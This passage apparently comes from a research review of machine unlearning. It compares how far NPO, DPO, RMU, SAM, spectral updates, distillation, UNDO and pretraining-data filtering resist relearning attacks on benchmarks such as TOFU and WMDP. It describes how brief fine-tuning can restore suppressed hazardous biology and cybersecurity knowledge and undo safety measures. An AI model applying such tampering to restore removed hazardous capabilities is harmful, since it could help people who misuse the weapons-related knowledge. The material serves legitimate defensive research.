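Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, ran relearning tests on networks small enough to inspect in full. Each network has two layers and is trained to classify whether a list of true-or-false variables satisfies a logical formula. The formula consists of several clauses and is true when all the variables in at least one clause are true. After training, some neurons in the first layer have large positive weights on exactly the variables of one clause, so a researcher can see where the network stores that clause. Each clause represents a concept that might need to be unlearned.

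They erased a clause with gradient ascent, a task vector or distillation. The task vector method trains a copy of the network further on the clause, then moves the original network's weights by the same amount in the opposite direction. Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one on data without the clause. They tuned each method in one standard setting until the network no longer recognized the erased clause but still recognized the others.

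Then they retrained the networks only on the other clauses. They counted a clause as recovered if, within 60 steps, the network recognized at least 80% of the inputs that satisfied it.

| Erasure method | Cosine distance from original weights | Recovered, clauses with separate variables | Recovered, clauses with shared variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Below 0.01 | 46% | 83% |
| Task vector | Below 0.02 | 83% | 100% |
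| Distillation | About 1 | 0% | 6% |

A cosine distance of 0 means the weights point in the same direction as before, and 1 means they are at right angles to that direction. Gradient ascent and task vectors barely changed the weights, and the erased clause often came back even when the retraining data had no examples of it. It came back more often when clauses shared variables.

The distilled network is close to a never-learned control, though an imperfect one, because it started from random weights and trained without the erased clause. When the retraining data contained all the clauses, including the erased one, the distilled networks still failed to reach 80% every time, though they succeeded when trained on the erased clause alone. They may therefore be slow to learn an additional clause, which would make their failure to recover the erased clause when retrained on unrelated data less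 informative. A network trained from scratch on the remaining clauses would be a cleaner comparison.

Kodama and colleagues also asked how the weights moved during recovery. Retraining might have disturbed a shallow erasure by accident, or it might have pushed the weights back the way they came. For each neuron and clause, let $d_0$ be the difference between the original and the erased weights, and $d_f$ the difference between the retrained and the erased weights. They split $d_f$ into a part parallel to $d_0$ and a part at right angles to it, and computed

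$$\text{parallel fraction} = \frac{\|d_f^{\parallel}\|}{\|d_f\|}$$

Moving the weights at random would give about 0.4 for a clause with four variables and 0.3 for one with eight. After retraining on unrelated clauses, the average for the erased clause was between 0.98 and 1.00 for both gradient ascent and task vectors, which shows that the weights had moved back along the path they took during erasure.

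This number may be less surprising than it looks. All the variables in a clause play the same role, so almost any training will tend to move their weights up or down together. If both erasure and retraining do that, their movements will be parallel whatever the cause. The fraction also ignores the sign, so it would be just as high if retraining had moved the weights further in the direction of erasure. The return of the clause indicates that they moved back.

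The study did not test DPO or NPO. Its result for gradient ascent is relevant to NPO, which also lowers the probability of unwanted text, but it may not carry over to language models, which have many more ways to store a fact than a two-layer network.

### A theory of faster relearning

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory of how such a return could happen in language models. It was written for the loss of safety training, but they also apply it to unlearning. Let $S$ be the probability that a response does not express the forgotten knowledge. At any point in a response, the model's next-token distribution is a mixture:

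$$\pi = S\,\pi^{+} + (1 - S)\,\pi^{-}$$

Here $\pi^{+}$ is the distribution of the next token among responses that end up withholding the knowledge, and $\pi^{-}$ is the distribution among responses that end up revealing it. A small change $\Delta z$ in the scores of the tokens at that position then changes $S$ by about

$$\Delta S \approx S(1-S)\,(\pi^{+} - \pi^{-}) \cdot \Delta z$$

The full theorem adds up such terms over all positions in a response.

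Unlearning can raise $S$ without changing $\pi^{-}$, as in the lock example, where the answer became rarer but its wording stayed the same. Two models that withhold a fact equally often can respond differently to the same retraining, because the change in $S$ depends partly on $\pi^{-}$. This change also depends on how strongly an update on one text affects the model's predictions on another. If the retraining text is more closely coupled to the revealing responses than to the withholding ones, $S$ can fall even though the text contains nothing the model was supposed to forget.

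To test the theory, Huang and colleagues trained models in three stages, all with supervised fine-tuning. The first stage taught a behavior such as safe answers or positive film reviews, the second reversed it, and the third taught it again. They started the third stage from models whose behavior closely matched the original model's. Although these models scored similarly, those that had spent longer in the first stage relearned the behavior faster. The pattern held for safety, for positive and negative sentiment, and for a broadly misaligned style of answering, with three repetitions of each run.

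These experiments vary how much a model learned earlier, which makes them a graded version of the never-learned control. But they test behavior rather than facts, and none of them used an unlearning method. Huang and colleagues describe them as consistent with the theory rather than a direct measurement, because the quantities in the theorem are too large to compute for a language model.

They state two further limits. The theory covers gradient ascent and NPO followed by ordinary fine-tuning, but they leave its extension to DPO for future work. It also covers only knowledge acquired in fine-tuning, because it assumes that the pattern of influence between texts stays fairly stable during training. They consider this assumption reasonable for fine-tuning but not for pretraining. The theory therefore applies to knowledge about the invented authors in TOFU but not to most hazardous knowledge,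 which models acquire in pretraining.

### Names that return with the form of the question

If retraining works through similarity between texts, it matters what kind of similarity counts. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, compared similarity of topic with similarity of sentence form. They took a Llama-2-7B model that knew the TOFU authors and made it unlearn ten of them. The test questions asked for an author's full name, given a place and date of birth. They then retrained the model on one of two sets:

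- Other questions about the same authors, such as where an author was born or which awards he or she had won.
- Questions in the same form as the test questions, but about authors whom the model was supposed to remember.

Similarity of form was calculated by dividing the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another by the length of the longer sentence, then subtracting the result from 1. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second.

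Unlike most others, this study includes a control model trained without the ten authors. After retraining on either set, this model named none of the authors correctly at any check up to 47 steps, so neither set revealed the answers.

In one series of tests, retraining unlearned models on questions of the same form brought back 20% of the names after 11 steps, 80% after 23, and 70% at the end. Retraining on questions about the same authors brought back none. Questions of the same form also restored more names than questions about the same authors after unlearning with NPO and with a third method, SCRUB. There were only about ten test questions, so each counts for about ten percentage points, but the contrast with the control is clear. At least some of the names were still in the weights after NPO.

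Yoon, Hong and colleagues explain the result by dividing the answers into template words and keywords. In "The author's full name is Hina Ameen", the first five words are a template, and the name is the fact to forget. Because many answers share the template, unlearning lowers its probability repeatedly, and the prediction error rose faster on template words than on names. When they supplied the template, the model completed about 90% of the answers with the right name. The template acts much like the gate in the illustration, and retraining on any answer that contains it can reopen it.

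The paper on BLUR, an earlier benchmark, concluded that what matters most is whether the retraining text shares a topic with the forgotten material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues point out that BLUR's retraining sets differed in size, so some models got more retraining than others. When they equalized the number of steps and took each model's best score, most of the advantage of a shared topic disappeared. For Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler text restored about as much as passages on Harry Potter. That comparison measured word overlap with the original model's answers, so some of the rise could come from the model writing proper sentences again rather than from recovered knowledge.

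They also tested knowledge from pretraining, which the theory of Huang and colleagues does not cover. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter questions, retraining the model on passages about Harry Potter had little effect, although the passages fully or partly answered five of the ten test questions. Retraining on trivia questions of the same form about other fictional worlds had a strong effect, and the model's scores sometimes matched or exceeded those of the original model. This test had no control model that had never learned the material, and a GPT-4o judge graded how well each response answered the question, so fluency may have raised the scores.

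Their remedy is to reword the forget set before unlearning, so that the answers don't all appear in a single template. In a test with gradient ascent, retraining recovered no names once unlearning on the reworded questions had run for 50 steps. Rewording also reduced the damage to other knowledge. The average score on the TOFU material to be kept was 0.16 after ordinary unlearning and 0.31 after unlearning with rewording. The models that readily recovered names had thus lost much of their ability to answer questions about the other authors. Some of the effect of retraining was to repair that ability, but the repaired models could give the forgotten names only because those names had survived.

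### Facts about celebrities

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared DPO and NPO on real facts that models had learned in pretraining. Their main dataset, FaithUn, has 664 questions about 200 celebrities. They trained the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 to unlearn 5% of the questions, or about 33. DPO used "I can't answer the question" as the preferred response, and both methods included a term to protect other knowledge. Unlearning stopped when accuracy on the questions to be forgotten was no better than guessing among three options.

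They then retrained each model on 10% of the forgotten questions, on 30% of them, or on 1,000 general instructions. They tested each model on forgotten questions that were not in the retraining data, excluding any that the unlearned model had still answered correctly, so every model started from 0%. The last three columns of the table give the accuracy after retraining.

| Model and method | Other celebrity facts | General ability | 10% of forgotten questions | 30% of forgotten questions | General instructions |
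|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 89.2 | 57.4 | – | – | – |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 58.4 | 54.0 | 68.4 | 73.3 | 16.7 |
| Llama, DPO | 81.5 | 56.9 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama, NPO | 77.6 | 59.5 | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 |
| Llama, SSIUU | 84.7 | 56.3 | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen, original | 74.8 | 55.5 | – | – | – |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 36.2 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 66.7 | 63.6 |
| Qwen, DPO | 60.8 | 53.0 | 47.6 | 58.8 | 36.4 |
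| Qwen, NPO | 72.6 | 56.7 | 23.3 | 47.9 | 18.2 |
| Qwen, SSIUU | 75.9 | 60.0 | 4.8 | 29.4 | 13.0 |

(SSIUU is the remedy that Yang, Kim and colleagues propose.)

The scores suggest that fewer facts returned after NPO than after DPO, but they are weaker evidence of remaining knowledge than they appear. Because the test kept only questions the model had answered wrongly, a model that guessed again would rise from 0% to about 33%. With about 20 questions, guessing in a single run could easily give anything from 15% to 55%. The only DPO or NPO result above that range is the 58.8% for DPO on Qwen. Yang, Kim and colleagues also report the highest score reached during retraining, which raises the figures, and they did not test a model that had never learned the facts for comparison.

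Their results on TOFU are more convincing for DPO. The forget set had 40 questions, and the score was word overlap with the correct answers. DPO lowered the score from 90 to 20, but retraining on 10% of the forget set, or four questions, brought the score on the rest back to 87. A model not trained on data about the authors in TOFU also gets some words right, and scored 36 in tests by Maini and colleagues. Such overlap might account for much of the 49 that gradient ascent reached after the same retraining, but not for DPO's 87. The TOFU table omits NPO because the model failed to converge and tended to collapse.

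Yang, Kim and colleagues then looked inside the Llama model to see whether unlearning had weakened the neurons that support an answer or strengthened others that oppose it. They measured the influence of a neuron with value $h$ on the probability $P$ of the answer by

$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P}{\partial h}$$

A neuron with a positive $A$ supports the answer, and one with a negative $A$ opposes it. They argue that positive influence should have fallen if unlearning had erased the facts. In most of the unlearned models, however, negative influence grew by more than positive influence fell. They call the newly opposing neurons "spurious unlearning neurons".

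A related sign of suppression appeared after gradient ascent with a retain loss. Readouts from the model's later layers favored the correct answer over a random wrong one only about 20% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. To score so far below chance, the network must still contain some information about which answer is right.

Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty whenever a training step changes the influence of the opposing parameters. The intention is that the loss can then fall only through a reduction in positive influence. If $I^-$ is the set of parameters with negative influence and $\lambda$ sets the strength, the loss at step $t$ is

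$$\mathcal{L}_t + \lambda \sum_{i \in I^-} \left(A_i^{\,t-1} - A_i^{\,t}\right)^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the loss for gradient ascent with a retain loss. SSIUU had the lowest accuracy after retraining in all six FaithUn comparisons and also kept the most other celebrity facts. On TOFU, its score after retraining on four questions was 32, below what a never-learned model might get.

These are good results for such small tests, but the measure of influence cannot confirm that the knowledge was erased. In the gate illustration, the influence of the knowledge on the score is $k \times g$, which is zero once the gate is closed, even though $k$ is still 4.9. A fall in positive influence may therefore mean either that the knowledge was erased or that something upstream or downstream is blocking it.

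### The WMDP benchmark and its missing control

Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and others published WMDP, the usual multiple-choice test for hazardous knowledge, in 2024 together with the unlearning method RMU. WMDP includes 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity, along with texts to forget and texts to retain. It is called a proxy because the questions test knowledge related to weapons and attacks, not the ability to build a weapon or carry out an attack. With so many biology questions, chance moves the score by only a point or two, so WMDP measures small changes far better than a 20-question test.

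Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that both DPO and NPO reduced accuracy on the biology questions to near chance, but that much of the lost accuracy could be recovered. Less could be recovered after NPO than after DPO, and NPO also did slightly less damage to general ability.

A control model that never learned the tested knowledge is much harder to build for WMDP than for TOFU. WMDP tests knowledge from pretraining, so a developer would have to pretrain a second model on data without it. Without such a control, it is hard to tell how much of a recovered score comes from surviving knowledge rather than general biology and sensible guessing. A large recovery still suggests surviving knowledge if the retraining was brief and its data contained nothing relevant.

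### Whether NPO removes more than DPO

Less of the forgotten material came back after NPO than after DPO in five of the six comparisons on celebrity facts, and also on hazardous biology. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found the same for the names of TOFU authors. DPO stopped the model from giving the names after fewer steps of unlearning, but nearly all of them returned within a few steps of retraining. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training made private email addresses more recoverable in a model that had once learned them, but not in one that never had. This recovery was much weaker after NPO unlearning.

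NPO might do better because it damages the model more. A model that writes gibberish about biology would need a lot of retraining before it could state any biological fact, even if the fact were still in its weights. NPO produced such a model in the WMDP test by Fan, Wang and colleagues, and the model collapsed under NPO in the TOFU test by Yang, Kim and colleagues. But damage to general ability can't be the whole explanation. Both NPO models in the celebrity-facts comparison had higher general ability than the corresponding DPO models, and NPO also had a slight advantage in general ability in the hazardous-biology comparison. General tests could still miss damage confined to the forgotten subject.

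NPO might also suppress the answer more deeply than DPO without erasing it, because NPO's loss can fall only if the unwanted answer becomes less likely. In the gate illustration, pushing the score down to −5 instead of 0 doubles the time needed to restore it, yet the knowledge still returns to its original value of 5. Relearning can therefore be slower even when nothing was erased.

NPO may remove part of the knowledge, but it does not reliably remove all of it. After retraining, the model treated with NPO recovered some TOFU names, while the model that had never learned them recovered none. The 4-bit rounding test on Harry Potter also supports this conclusion.

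Researchers could separate these explanations by retraining a DPO model, an NPO model and a control model that never learned the forgotten material. They would train each on that material and on a similar subject new to all three. If NPO had mainly damaged the model, the NPO model would learn both subjects slowly. If NPO had suppressed the old subject, the model would learn it faster than the new one. If NPO had erased the old subject, the model would learn both at about the same rate as the control. None of these studies made that comparison, so the evidence supports the claim that NPO's effect is harder to reverse than DPO's, but does not yet show that NPO removes more knowledge.

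## Experiments with methods meant to make removal last

Retraining brings back at least some of the knowledge that DPO and NPO suppress. The cause could be the loss, the rule that turns it into weight changes, or the starting weights. Researchers seeking more lasting removal have changed each of these, so their experiments also show how much each contributes to the weakness. Their retraining tests cover NPO and related losses but not DPO. The results probably apply to DPO too, because it also starts from existing weights and uses a loss computed from outputs.

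### The same loss with a different update

NPO usually runs with the optimizer AdamW, which scales the update of each weight separately. Without its running averages, AdamW would move every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, instead treat each weight matrix as a whole. They write its gradient as $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain directions in the layer's output and input, and $\Sigma$ contains the strength of the gradient along each pair of directions. The spectral update ignores the strengths:

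$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^\top$$

Every direction in the gradient then gets a step of the same size, set by the learning rate $\eta$. Suppose the gradient is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its strength is 4 along the direction (1, 1) and 2 along (1, −1). All four entries are positive, so the simplified AdamW step is a matrix of ones, which doesn't change the layer's response to the input (1, −1). The spectral step is the identity matrix, which changes the response to both inputs equally. Computing the exact decomposition at every step would take too long for a language model, so Choi and colleagues use three existing optimizers that approximate it. Of these, SOAP did best.

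The gate illustration suggests that the update rule matters. If the gate and the knowledge had moved at the same speed, training would have removed 20% of the knowledge instead of 2%. But the simplified AdamW step and the spectral step are identical for single numbers, so the illustration can't show which is better for a real network.

To find out, Choi and colleagues had models unlearn 10% of TOFU and then retrained them on a random tenth of the forgotten questions. They tracked extraction strength. If an answer has $n$ tokens and the model needs the first $k$ to complete the rest exactly, then

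$$\text{extraction strength} = 1 - \frac{k}{n}$$

A model that completes a 10-token answer after two tokens scores 0.8, and one that needs nine scores 0.1.

The experiments covered NPO, RMU (a method that trains activations) and gradient ascent with a retain loss. Each method ended with lower extraction strength under the spectral update rule than under AdamW. NPO had the lowest final extraction strength of the three under both rules. With the spectral rule, NPO stayed close throughout to a control model that had never been trained on the forgotten authors.

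This result is encouraging for NPO, but extraction strength measures only exact wording, and a model may still retain a fact while wording it differently. The models had also learned about these authors in a short round of fine-tuning, whereas WMDP tests knowledge from pretraining. On WMDP's biology questions, NPO with AdamW lowered accuracy from 63.9% to 51.2%, and spectral NPO lowered it to 40.9%. Guessing would give 25%, so both models still retained considerable knowledge before any retraining.

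Spectral optimizers do better partly because they unlearn faster. On the 5% TOFU task with a 1-billion-weight model, NPO's overall score was 0.54 with AdamW and 0.67 with SOAP. Choi and colleagues explain that NPO with AdamW had not finished unlearning within ten epochs. On the 10% task, both optimizers scored 0.69. The retraining test used the 10% task, so unfinished unlearning is a less likely explanation for its result. A spectral update takes more computation per step, but in Choi and colleagues' test with NPO it reached the retrained model's loss in fewer steps and less time.

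### Training against small changes to the weights

Retraining is a change to the weights, so a developer can try to make unlearning withstand such changes in advance. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, combine NPO with an existing technique called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the NPO loss.
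2. Shift the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises this loss fastest, which is the direction that undoes the unlearning.
3. Compute the gradient of the NPO loss again at the shifted weights.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with this second gradient, plus the usual gradient of the retain loss.

For a small $\rho$, this is approximately the same as minimizing

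$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) + \rho\, \big\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)\big\|$$

The second term penalizes steepness, or how sharply the loss responds to a small change in the weights. In the gate illustration, the slope of the score with respect to the gate equals the knowledge $k$, so penalizing steepness would reduce the knowledge. But NPO's weight fades as suppression deepens, so deeper suppression can also shrink the penalty without any loss of knowledge.

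Fan, Jia and colleagues applied the method to Zephyr-7B, using biology texts from WMDP as the forget set, and then retrained the model on 20, 40 or 60 of those texts. The table gives the model's accuracy on the biology questions, which was about 64% before unlearning. The last column is for three passes through 20 texts, and the other retraining columns are for one pass.

| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Before retraining | 20 texts | 40 texts | 60 texts | 20 texts, three passes |
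|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 43% | 27% | 55% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| The same with SAM | 46% | 28% | 35% | 55% | 56% | 47% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU with SAM | 57% | 34% | 58% | 59% | 60% | 59% |

Retraining on 40 texts restored the NPO model almost to its original accuracy. SAM slowed the recovery, but retraining on 60 texts still restored 29 of the 38 points that unlearning had removed. The full set has about 24,000 texts, so 60 are unlikely to contain the answers to most of the questions. Much of the knowledge had evidently survived unlearning, with or without SAM.

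Four other ways of smoothing the loss, such as averaging over random shifts of the weights, also slowed the recovery, but none did better than SAM. The gains were smaller on MUSE. After retraining, the score for verbatim recall of news articles was 56.6 with NPO and 51.5 with SAM, compared with 58.3 before unlearning. The size of the shift, 0.01 by default, also needs tuning. On the Harry Potter books, a shift of 0.001 gave little protection, while with a shift of 0.1 the score for knowledge the model was meant to keep fell from 35 to 24.

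SAM also changed the start of the model's answers. Fan, Jia and colleagues gave the models adversarial prompts and measured, token by token, how far their predictions diverged from the original model's. With NPO alone, the divergence was small over the first few tokens, and adding SAM increased it. They compare this with the shallow safety training that Qi and colleagues described, but the chat models in that work showed the reverse pattern, with the largest divergence in the first few tokens.

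SAM requires three gradients per step instead of two, so each step takes about 50% more computation. Unlearning took only 125 steps in these experiments, so the total added computation is small.

### A loss on internal activations

RMU, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*, replaces the loss on outputs with a loss on activations:

1. Choose one layer and a random vector $u$ of length 1, and keep both fixed throughout training.
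2. Run hazardous text through the model and measure the squared distance between the layer's activations $h_\theta(t)$ at each token $t$ and the target $c\,u$, where $c$ sets the target's length.
3. Run ordinary Wikipedia text through both the model and a frozen copy, and measure the squared distance between their activations at the same layer.
4. Change the weights of this layer and the two before it to reduce the sum of the two distances, with a factor $\alpha$ that sets how strongly to protect ordinary text.

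In symbols, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\|h_\theta(t) - c\,u\|^2\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\|h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{ref}}(t)\|^2\big]$$

Suppose the layer has only two activations, which are (1, 0) for some hazardous word. If $u$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ is 10, the target is (6, 8), and its squared distance from the activations is 89. Training moves the activations toward this target, which is ten times as large as the original activations and points in an arbitrary direction. Experiments by Li, Pan and colleagues suggest that later layers have difficulty processing such large activations.

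On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%, while accuracy on general knowledge questions fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Linear probes trained on the activations of each layer did only slightly better than guessing. RMU also sharply lowered performance on closely related subjects, namely introductory virology and computer security. Li, Pan and colleagues say that RMU may obfuscate knowledge more than it unlearns it, because it changes only three layers.

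Later retraining tests support this suspicion. In the table above, retraining on 20 texts raised the RMU model from 34% to 61%, whereas the NPO model reached only 43%. In the 2026 comparison by Choi and colleagues, extraction strength rebounded sharply after RMU with AdamW, and it ended lower after NPO with either update rule.

Fan, Jia and colleagues attribute RMU's weakness to the fact that it trains only three layers, while retraining can change the whole network. They found that RMU became more durable when SAM shifted the weights of more layers. But their results suggest that the number of layers is not the main reason. Gradient ascent with a retain loss isn't confined to three layers, yet its accuracy rose by 28 points after retraining on 20 texts, compared with 27 for RMU and 17 for NPO.

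General damage to the model doesn't explain why NPO resisted retraining better than gradient ascent in this comparison. Both methods left the model with almost the same general knowledge, but accuracy recovered faster after gradient ascent. Damage confined to biology could still explain NPO's advantage, which had nearly disappeared after 40 texts.

### Training a new network on the old one's outputs

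A model's outputs can look right while the unwanted knowledge remains, and researchers can't easily tell how much of this problem comes from remaining flaws in the outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a model to produce nearly perfect outputs. They first trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English text alone. The English-only model represented the ideal result of unlearning Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's token probabilities on both languages, until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero.

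The bilingual model now behaved almost exactly like the English-only model, which had never learned Korean. But when the researchers trained both on Korean text, the bilingual model learned the language much faster. They also trained a randomly initialized network to match the English-only model, and this network learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The results were similar when the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. In each case the researchers retrained the models at several learning rates for 500 steps and compared the fastest recoveries.

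This is the real-network counterpart of the gate illustration. It is also stronger evidence about NPO than its indirect setup might suggest, because even if NPO met its ideal of making a model behave exactly like a retrained one, knowledge could remain in the old weights.

Distillation can keep hidden knowledge out of a new network (the student) because the student is trained only on the outputs of the old network (the teacher). If the teacher suppresses a fact everywhere in the training text, nothing in that text trains the student to encode it. The student's weights also start out random, so they hold no earlier copy of the fact to recover.

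Developers don't have an ideal model to imitate, so Lee, Foote and colleagues used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They made these with gradient ascent plus a retain loss, RMU, and MaxEnt, which makes the model's predictions on unwanted text as uniform as possible. With all three methods, the students recovered the forgotten ability more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The results were weakest with the RMU teacher in arithmetic. That teacher had kept only 62% accuracy on the problems it should still solve, compared with 80% for the MaxEnt teacher.

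The experiments did not include NPO or DPO teachers. The method should work for NPO if NPO suppresses the harmful text thoroughly, but distillation passes on anything the teacher still expresses. In the lock example, if "Insert" appears in the distillation text, the student will learn to continue it with "the wrench". A DPO model that refuses direct questions but uses the same facts in harmless contexts could pass on even more.

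### Resetting only part of the network

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. They replace its weights $\theta$ with

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind normally used to start a new network, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network to discard and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha$ at 0, the network stays as it was, and with both numbers at 1, it is entirely new. The damaged network then learns from the outputs of the undamaged one until it has regained at least 95% of its performance on the material to be kept, or has used all the available training data once. They call the method UNDO.

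The gate illustration suggests why partial damage helps. With $\alpha$ at 0.6 and no noise, the suppressed knowledge shrinks from 4.9 to 2.0, and the time needed to restore the score rises from 0.20 to 0.84. A model that never learned the fact needs 1.50.

A larger $\alpha$ made recovery slower, but repair required more computation. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 helped noticeably for Korean, while multiplication and division benefited only at about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. After 500 steps of retraining on these tasks, SAM lost much of its effect, and UNDO retained more.

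The advantage was less clear on WMDP. With Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed the recovery of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but the model's general-knowledge score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between durability and general ability. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect the repair was too short, because it used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. If so, a developer with more computing power could get better results, but the researchers have not shown this.

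### Never teaching the material

Developers can also filter the pretraining data and train a new model from scratch, rather than modify an existing one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, after removing texts related to biological threats. Their pipeline first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier checked the rest and discarded those it classified as containing hazardous knowledge. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In their strictest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the blocklist flagged.

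The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the WMDP biology texts for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They withstood this retraining far better than models protected by circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that pushes activations on harmful text to be at right angles to the original ones. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

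Choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy on the standard WMDP biology test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a test in which the model never sees the options together. In the earlier results with NPO, a rise from 26% to 43% could come from learning a shortcut such as choosing the longest answer, but a rise to 63% is much harder to explain that way.

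O'Brien and colleagues did not test NPO, but their filtered models could provide the control that WMDP has lacked. A researcher could apply NPO to the unfiltered model, then compare how quickly that model and the filtered one learn the hazardous material.

### Durability and cost

The table compares each method with ordinary NPO. The tests differ in models, data and length of retraining, so only the rows for SAM and RMU are directly comparable.

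| Method | What changes | Durability after retraining | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral NPO | Update rule | Extraction strength close to that of a model that never learned the material, on TOFU | More computation per step, but fewer steps |
| NPO with SAM | Point at which the gradient is computed | 55% on hazardous biology after 60 texts, against 63% for NPO | About half as much again per step |
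| RMU | Loss acts on activations | 61% on hazardous biology after 20 texts, against 43% for NPO | Low, with three layers trained |
| Distillation after unlearning | All weights are new | Sometimes close to a model trained on filtered data; not tested with NPO | Training a new network |
| UNDO | Old weights are partly reset | Grows with the size of the reset; not tested with NPO | 60–80% of full retraining at the strongest setting |
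| Filtering | Pretraining data | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps | Under 1% extra, but only as part of a new pretraining run |

The old weights seem to be the main reason removal does not last. The experiment with English and Korean supports this most directly, because it held the outputs nearly constant and varied only the starting weights. The update rule also matters, at least for facts learned in fine-tuning. Moving the loss from outputs to activations, as RMU does, did not make removal last longer.

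For an existing model, NPO with SAM or spectral updates takes much less compute than distillation but gives less assurance that the removal will last. Distillation makes more sense for developers who already plan to train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, since they only need to add an unlearning step beforehand.

### What filtering fails to prevent

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defenses withstood both retraining and a supplied abstract.

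Developers who keep their weights private could use this by giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive biology only when it serves trusted users. If a model's weights are published, anyone can supply it with that material.

Further training can also teach a filtered model the material that was removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of further training isn't much, and that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain, noting that the WMDP texts and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. They also tried mixing false biology texts into the later stage of pretraining to make hazardous facts harder to learn, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

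Filtering also appears not to prevent harmful behaviors, such as writing insults or agreeing to dangerous requests. Other researchers had found that, after safety training, models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained some of these models, the ones trained on filtered data were not consistently more resistant to the retraining.

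They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies that need no special knowledge. A model may also need to recognize an insult to avoid writing one. If they are right, a developer could filter a toxin's recipe out of the pretraining data but would still need a method such as DPO to make the model decline requests for abusive text.
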